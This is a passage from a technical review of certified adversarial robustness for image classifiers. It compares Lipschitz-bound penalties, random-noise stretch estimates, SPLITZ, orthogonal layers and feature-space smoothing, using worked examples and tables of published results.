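This conversion allows for the worst case, in which the changes to all the pixels push the embedding in the same direction. A designer can avoid the conversion by measuring image distances in the ℓ∞ norm from the start, because the proof works for any distance measure. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector for ℓ₂ changes and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ changes. If the feature uses a single pixel with a weight of 1, both constants are 1, so the ℓ∞ radius is as large as the ℓ₂ radius and dividing by 28 would lose most of the guarantee. If the feature gives each of the 784 pixels a weight of 1/28,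 the constants are 1 and 28, and the conversion loses nothing.

### Why lowering L need not enlarge the radius

Reducing L may not increase the ratio r/L, because r tends to fall with L, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. A network that stretches distances less also brings its embeddings closer to the prototypes of other classes. The first row below repeats the example above, and the other rows show possible outcomes of halving L.

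| What happens to the embedding | L | d⁻ | d⁺ | r | r/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Every distance halves | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| The network switches to features that need less stretching | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| The classes begin to merge | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The second row is the rescaling problem again, in which the embedding shrinks and nothing else changes. Only the third row improves the guarantee.

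The guaranteed radius r/L also can't exceed t, the distance from x to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently, because moving to that image shifts the embedding by at least r and at most L·t. Lowering L therefore enlarges the guaranteed radius only if the decision boundary moves further from x or if r/L was already well below t.

The same inequality means that any successful attack can be used to test the bound. If an attack changes the label with a perturbation shorter than r/L, the network must have stretched that perturbation by a factor of more than L, so the bound is false. Khan and colleagues could run this test on the Carlini-Wagner attacks they already have by comparing the length of each successful perturbation with r/0.032 for the same image.

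### Requested, measured, true and certified bounds

Four different numbers go by the name of a Lipschitz bound, and the theorem is valid with only two of them.

- The requested bound is the threshold in the penalty. Training may or may not meet it.
- The measured stretch ratio comes from sampled pairs of images. Each pair's ratio is at most the true constant, and an average over pairs is usually much lower.
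- The true Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs. It makes the theorem valid, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, and Luo and colleagues add that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can even approximate it well in general.
- A certified upper bound is a number that a calculation proves to be at least as large as the true constant. It also makes the theorem valid, though the radius may be smaller than necessary.

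*SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) gives an example of a network small enough to analyse by hand. It has three inputs, which the first layer multiplies by 2, 2 and 1. The activation function is a ReLU capped at 1, and the last layer adds the three results. The "image" is (1, −1, 0), and the attacker can move it by up to 0.1.

Within that distance, the first unit stays at its cap, because 2 × 0.9 is still more than 1, and the second stays at zero. Only the third can change, so the output changes by at most as much as the third input, and the Lipschitz constant within the ball is 1. Elsewhere all three units can be active at once, which gives a constant of √(2² + 2² + 1²) = 3 over all inputs. The product of the two layers' spectral norms is 2 × √3, or about 3.5. (Zhong and Tandon give 4.) A small random step changes the output only if it raises the third input, and the average change in output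 per unit of step length, over all directions, is 0.25.

| Number used for L | Value | r/L if r = 0.02 | Valid guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stretch on random neighbours | 0.25 | 0.080 | no |
| True constant within 0.1 of the image | 1 | 0.020 | yes |
| True constant over all inputs | 3 | 0.007 | yes |
| Product of layer norms | 3.5 | 0.006 | yes |

An attacker who raises the third input by just over 0.02 moves the output by more than r, so the radius of 0.080 in the first row is wrong. The radius in the last row is valid, but it is less than a third of the real one.

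In deep networks, the product of layer norms can be a very loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues describe an approximation for very wide layers whose steepest directions are unrelated. In that case, the constant is smaller than the product by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or roughly 30,000 in total for a ten-layer network. The layers of real networks are not independent, so this smaller value is not a guaranteed bound.

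Several methods give tighter results. LipSDP finds an upper bound by solving an optimisation problem over matrices. LipMIP computes exact constants for ReLU networks in the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms, but exact calculation is infeasible for large networks. CLEVER samples gradients near an image and fits a statistical distribution to the largest ones to estimate the maximum. This estimate can be too low, so it does not certify anything.

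Khan and colleagues requested a bound of 0.032. For random neighbours, they measured a mean stretch of 0.028 on MNIST, where 25% of the sampled pairs exceeded the bound, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, where 95% did. They did not compute an upper bound, and they state that r/0.032 is not a certified radius.

### What random noise measures

It is possible to estimate how far these averages fall below the worst stretch. Suppose that the embedding is roughly linear near an image, with Jacobian J, d pixel values and k features. Let v be a random direction of length 1. Its squared length is 1 in total, so each of its d components has an average square of 1/d. The product of two different components averages zero, because their signs are independent. When ‖Jv‖² is written out and averaged, only the squared entries of J therefore remain, each multiplied by 1/d:

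E[ ‖Jv‖² ] = ‖J‖_F² / d

The root-mean-square stretch on random neighbours is therefore ‖J‖_F/√d.

The steepest stretch follows from the singular values of J. These are the factors s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_k by which J stretches k perpendicular directions, and J maps every direction perpendicular to all of them to zero. The squares of the singular values sum to ‖J‖_F². The largest square is at least the average, so s₁ is at least ‖J‖_F/√k, and

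steepest stretch / root-mean-square stretch ≥ √(d/k)

For the MNIST network, with 784 pixels and 16 features, this is the sevenfold gap mentioned earlier. The embedding responds to only 16 of the 784 perpendicular directions in the image, and on average only about 2% of a random step's squared length lies along them, whereas an attacker can put the whole step along the steepest one. If J stretches only one direction, the ratio reaches its maximum of √784 = 28. For the CIFAR-10 network, with 3,072 colour values and 64 features, the ratio lies between 6.9 and 55.

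The last two rows below apply these ratios to the measured means. The upper ends are approximate, because a mean is slightly lower than a root-mean-square.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested bound | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Mean stretch on random neighbours | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Sampled pairs above the requested bound | 25% | 95% |
| Steepest stretch, at least | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Steepest stretch, at most about | 0.8 | 4.5 |

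If the linear approximation holds, the steepest stretch at a typical MNIST image is at least six times the requested bound, even though the mean is below it. With an embedding radius of 0.10, the requested bound suggests that the classifier can withstand changes of length 3.1, but at a stretch of 0.20 the theorem guarantees robustness only to changes of length 0.5.

The approximation may fail at the distances that the penalty tests. In the MNIST experiments of Khan and colleagues, the noise has 784 independent components, so its length hardly varies, and more than 99% of the neighbours lie between 2.6 and 3.0 from the image. The penalty therefore almost never compares two images that are 0.2 apart. Suppose the embedding moves by 0.08 over the first 0.2 of a step of length 2.8 and then stops. The stretch over the whole step is 0.029, which satisfies the requested bound, but the stretch over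 the first 0.2 is 0.4.

The CIFAR-10 figure also depends on the units. The program divides pixel values by each colour channel's standard deviation, about a quarter of the brightness range, before passing them to the network. If Khan and colleagues measured image distances after this step, the mean stretch in ordinary pixel units is about four times as large, or 0.33.

### How L, λ and the noise size were chosen

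Khan and colleagues tried nine requested bounds between 0 and 1. Some, such as 0.032 and 0.707, are square roots of round numbers (0.001 and 0.5) because the penalty uses L².

When the bound was 0.707 or higher, the penalty fell below 0.0001 and had almost no influence on training. Khan and colleagues infer that an ordinarily trained network never multiplies distances by more than about 0.7. Their evidence supports this only for random neighbours. A network that multiplies the length of random steps by just under 0.7 would multiply the length of steps in its steepest direction by several times as much.

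The loss curves for L = 0.032 and L = 0 nearly coincided on all three datasets. Setting L = 0 removes the hinge, so the penalty applies to all movement. On CIFAR-10, a bound of 0.032 makes little difference because, at the measured mean stretch of 0.081, the allowance L²d² reduces the penalty on a pair by only 16%. The similarity is harder to explain on MNIST, where three quarters of the pairs satisfy the bound of 0.032 and incur no penalty, whereas every pair would incur one with L = 0. Khan and colleagues also describe 0.032 as the smallest value still distinguishable from 0, which fits poorly with curves that nearly coincide.

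They chose 0.032 partly because lower values did not improve robustness further. However, the curves they present for this comparison show the smoothing penalty and the classification loss, not accuracy under attack. A penalty that levels off during training is only indirect evidence about robustness.

The penalty weight had a much clearer effect. Khan and colleagues kept L at 0.032 and tried six values of λ from 1 to 100. The table shows three of them.

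| Dataset | λ | Pairs above the bound | Mean stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
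| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10 the mean stretch varies by a factor of six under the same requested bound, so the penalty weight λ mostly determined how smooth the network became. On Imagenette, the network lost more than half of its clean accuracy when it met the bound on 87% of pairs. With λ = 1, however, clean accuracy was 76.4%, slightly above the 73.2% of the unpenalised linear model in the main experiments. A light penalty may therefore not reduce clean accuracy on these photographs. Khan and colleagues used λ = 10 for their attacks, so it is unclear how much robustness a lighter penalty would provide.

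The third setting is the noise size σ. Khan and colleagues recommend basing it on the attacks the network should withstand, and tried six values from 0.03 to 0.5. On the two photograph collections, the penalty at the end of training was about a tenth as large with the largest σ as with the smallest. Distant neighbours satisfy the bound easily, because the permitted movement keeps growing with distance while the embedding moves only so far, so the smaller penalty doesn't show that more noise made the networks smoother. Khan and colleagues chose the smallest values at which the penalty stayed clearly active, which were 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on the photographs.

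They also advise choosing L with the attack budget in mind. By the theorem, a guarantee against an ℓ∞ budget of ε requires L to be at most r/(ε√d). But r is unknown before training and changes with L, so the formula can't set L in advance. A more informative approach would be to train with several values of L, compute r for held-out images, and divide it by the largest ratio of embedding change to input change that an attack on the embedding can find. The result would still not be a certificate, but it would avoid the sevenfold error of random sampling and would not improve merely because the embedding had shrunk.

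### A threshold on a computed bound

Zhong and Tandon apply a threshold to a calculated upper bound instead of to sampled pairs. They split the network after its first convolutional layer. For each training image, the program calculates how much this first part can stretch any change within a ball of radius γ. It does this as in the three-input example, by finding the units that cannot change anywhere in the ball, removing them from the weight matrices and multiplying the spectral norms of what remains. The loss is

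(1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · average over images of max(θ, calculated bound)

The maximum has the same purpose as the hinge, because the penalty doesn't affect the weights when an image's bound is below θ. Zhong and Tandon call θ learnable, but they set it to 0.5 in their experiments. Fixing it makes sense, because training could reduce the loss by lowering θ but never by raising it.

They compared thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on MNIST by certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the calculation guarantees a radius of at least a given size.

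| Threshold θ | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.1% | 78.2% | 60.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 79.0% | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.7% | 79.5% | 61.7% | 38.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 did not raise certified accuracy at any of the nine radii tested. This would be expected if r falls along with L. The differences are small enough that variation between training runs could explain them.

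SPLITZ obtains its value of r by adding noise when it classifies an image. The program adds Gaussian noise to the features from the first part many times, runs the rest of the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. This is a version of randomised smoothing, which normally adds the noise to the image itself. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading class has a probability of at least p, the answer cannot change until the features have moved by

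r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the first part of the network multiplies the size of any change to the image by at most 0.5, the radius in the image is 0.64 / 0.5 = 1.28.

The radius also cannot exceed γ, because the calculated bound holds only inside the ball. If the bound of 0.5 holds only within 1.0 of the image, the guarantee stops at 1.0. A larger ball allows a larger radius, but more units can usually change within it, which raises the bound. The program therefore searches for the γ that gives the largest guaranteed radius.

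The guarantee is statistical because it relies on an estimate of p. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhong and Tandon make this estimate from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with 99.9% confidence that it does not exceed the true value. This takes about 51 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor. Their table of earlier results gives the highest published figure for each method, and the figures in one row may come from networks trained with different amounts of noise.

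| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Randomised smoothing with a diffusion denoiser (extra data) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| SPLITZ | 71.3% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 43.2% |

SPLITZ does best at the larger radii, and the denoiser does best at the smaller ones. The pattern is similar on ImageNet, where the denoiser leads 54.3% to 43.2% at a radius of 1.0, and SPLITZ leads 23.9% to 13.1% at 3.0. These figures are from 2024, and newer methods may have surpassed them.

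All the radii are measured in the ℓ₂ norm. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes up to 4.6/255, well below the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At ImageNet's usual resolution of 224 × 224, even a radius of 3.0 covers only about 2/255.

The calculated bound becomes less useful deeper in the network. On MNIST, splitting after the first layer gave 62.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, while splitting after the second or third gave 51.0% and 49.4%. Zhong and Tandon attribute the drop to looser bounds. An embedding comes after all the convolutional layers, so a bound calculated for the embedding in Khan and colleagues' networks might be too loose to certify much.

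### Networks with a fixed bound

A designer can avoid requesting or estimating L by building every layer so that it cannot lengthen a change δ in its input. Luo and colleagues explain how to do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I. The squared length of Wδ is then δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀδ, so the layer preserves the length of every change. ReLU cannot lengthen a change either, so a chain of these layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever its depth.

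Ordinary weight updates would destroy this property. One solution is to train a different matrix B in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and to compute the weights from it with the Cayley transform:

W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹

The result is orthogonal for every such B, so training can adjust B freely. With two inputs, B has one free number, b, and W is a rotation by 2·arctan(b/2).

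The bound includes the classification head, so the network cannot shrink the embedding and then amplify it there. With the Lipschitz constant L fixed at 1, the guaranteed ℓ₂ radius is the gap between the two highest logits divided by √2. This is because changing the input by a distance m moves the logits by at most m, which changes the difference between any two of them by at most √2·m. Training can therefore enlarge the radius only by enlarging this gap. A gap of 0.2 guarantees a radius of about 0.14. One of the networks that Prach and Lampert tested had 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that radius.

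A simpler prototype classifier omits the embedding and compares pixels directly, so it needs no L and its guaranteed radius is r itself. This works on MNIST, but pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Voráček and Hein that instead uses LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a network's features. On CIFAR-10 it has 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy, but its guarantee covers changes up to a certain LPIPS distance, so it is not comparable with an ℓ₂ guarantee.

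### Smoothing the features with noise at test time

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, January 2026) is the most direct certified counterpart to a feature-smoothing penalty. It leaves the trained network unchanged and averages the network's embedding over many noisy copies of the image. Two nearby images have nearly the same distribution of noisy copies, so their average embeddings cannot differ much, even if the network's original embedding changes sharply between them.

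Their guarantee concerns the cosine similarity between embeddings of length 1. Let c be the average similarity between the embedding of the clean image and those of its noisy copies, and let S = (1 + c)/2. After any attack with an ℓ₂ length of up to ε, the similarity between the averaged embedding and the original clean embedding is at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula applies when Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. Suppose c is 0.9 and σ is 0.5. Then S is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(S) is 1.645. For an attack of length 0.25, the bound is 2Φ(1.145) − 1, or about 0.75. The similarity is certain to stay above 0.5 for attacks of up to about 0.49.

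If the head also compares embeddings by cosine similarity, this bound leads to a guarantee for the predicted class. Xia and colleagues tested three pretrained networks, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, on 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. They compared the method with randomised smoothing of the complete classifier.

| Network and method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
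|---|---|---|
| CLIP, feature smoothing | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, randomised smoothing | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| SigLIP 2, feature smoothing | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| SigLIP 2, randomised smoothing | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| EVA-CLIP, feature smoothing | 71.3% | 57.3% |
| EVA-CLIP, randomised smoothing | 71.0% | 54.5% |

For classification alone, neither method is consistently better. The advantage of feature smoothing is that one guarantee for the embedding can serve several tasks, though some tasks are much harder to certify than others. When SigLIP 2 was used to find the right caption for a photograph, clean accuracy was 67.7%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 was at most 29.2%. Many captions are similar, so a small movement of the embedding can change which one is closest. The figures in the table aren't comparable with those for SPLITZ on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

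Xia and colleagues also added a denoiser before each network and a small correction module after it, so that the network could tolerate the noise. Without these additions, CLIP's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 6.6% instead of 50.0%. They decided against retraining the network to keep its features stable under noise because this would take too much computation for large models.

For a small classifier, a feature-smoothing penalty could do that job. The hinge penalty of Khan and colleagues discourages the embedding from moving under random noise, and this certificate depends on that kind of stability. Stability under random noise does not ensure stability in the worst direction, but here the averaging protects against the worst direction, so the penalty would only have to keep the embedding steady under noise. Khan and colleagues classify each image from a single embedding, without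 averaging, so their results do not show how large a radius the penalty and averaging could certify together.
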